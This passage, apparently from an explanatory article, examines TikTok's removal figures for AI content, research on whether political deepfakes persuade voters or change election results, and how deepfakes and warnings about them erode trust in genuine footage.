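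According to Greer's figures, total views on the AI content that TikTok removed fell by 47%, less than the 53% drop in the number of items removed. The average removed item therefore had about 13% more views than in the previous six months (0.53 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 1.13). A few viral videos could explain this modest increase, but it doesn't suggest that TikTok was catching AI content any earlier.

Fact-checkers reviewed 13,000 videos in those six months, more than twice as many as before. After fact-checks, TikTok removed 80% more videos than in the previous period and kept 123% more out of the For You feed. Reviews still averaged between two and three videos per country per day across 30 countries, so a few hundred false alerts from candidates' dashboards could overwhelm the fact-checkers if TikTok sent them all for review.

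TikTok doesn't say how many of the political impersonation accounts it banned in that period used AI, and a fake account can use just a real photograph and a stolen name. These figures predate Likeness Detection, so they provide a baseline. If TikTok publishes the same figures for the first half of 2027, outsiders could compare the two periods, though the elections will be different.

### Do political deepfakes change votes?

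Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger ran experiments with 5,750 Americans for *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*. Nearly half of the participants believed in a scandal that never happened after watching a deepfake about it, but about as many believed it after reading the same story as text or hearing it as audio.

A deepfake can also damage a politician's reputation. Tom Dobber and colleagues showed some of their 278 Dutch participants a deepfake in which a Christian Democrat leader made an offensive joke about the crucifixion. These participants thought less of him than those who hadn't seen it, although their opinion of his party stayed about the same. The researchers measured attitudes straight after the video, so the effect might fade before people vote.

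Changing somebody's vote is harder than changing their opinion of one politician. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigning and found that campaign contact had, on average, no effect on whom people voted for in general elections. Most voters already had a preferred party, and a shocking deepfake, though different from a leaflet, has to overcome the same loyalty.

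Researchers who think the threat is overstated also point to the 2024 elections, which many had expected AI to disrupt. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI from that year and found no intention to deceive in half of them. They argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute identified 27 viral AI fakes or AI-driven smears in the British, French and European Parliament elections and found no evidence that they had changed a result.

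This is reasonably strong evidence against the idea that deepfakes routinely decide national elections. In the second round of France's 2022 presidential election, Macron won by about 5.5 million votes. If a million voters had seen a fake and one in 100 had switched from him to his opponent, the margin would have shrunk by only 20,000. The evidence is weaker for close races. A mayor may win by 300 votes, and no experiment has measured what happens when a convincing fake of a little-known candidate appears the night before the vote.

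AI has also improved a lot since 2024. Better fakes may fool more people, but in the experiments a written lie was about as convincing as a video, which suggests that realism isn't the main limit on persuasion. The bigger change may be in the number of fakes, because one person can now make a different one for every town or candidate. Unlike national politicians, most local candidates don't have a press office to deal with them.

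### The damage to trust

Some researchers worry more about deepfakes leaving people unsure what to believe than about deepfakes fooling them. In 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed versions of a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama to 2,005 people in Britain. The deceptive versions were more likely to leave viewers uncertain than to mislead them, and the uncertainty reduced their trust in news on social media.

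John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to think the videos they saw were fake, including the real ones, and didn't make them better at spotting manipulated videos. A politician who wants to deny a genuine recording could benefit from that suspicion, although video evidence has so far been harder to dismiss than written reports.

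Likeness Detection can do little about general distrust. The tool may remove some of the fakes that cause distrust, but it doesn't show voters which videos are real, and voters never see its dashboard. Heavy publicity about the tool before an election could lead people to doubt genuine footage. TikTok could reduce that risk by telling voters about specific fakes it has confirmed rather than repeatedly warning that any video might be fake.

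Removing a fake early has an advantage over correcting it later. In experiments published in 2026, Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky found that a deepfake continued to influence many people's judgement of the person in it even after they were warned it was fake, including some who believed the warning. A correction that reaches everyone may therefore help a candidate less than a report that stops half of those people from seeing the video.
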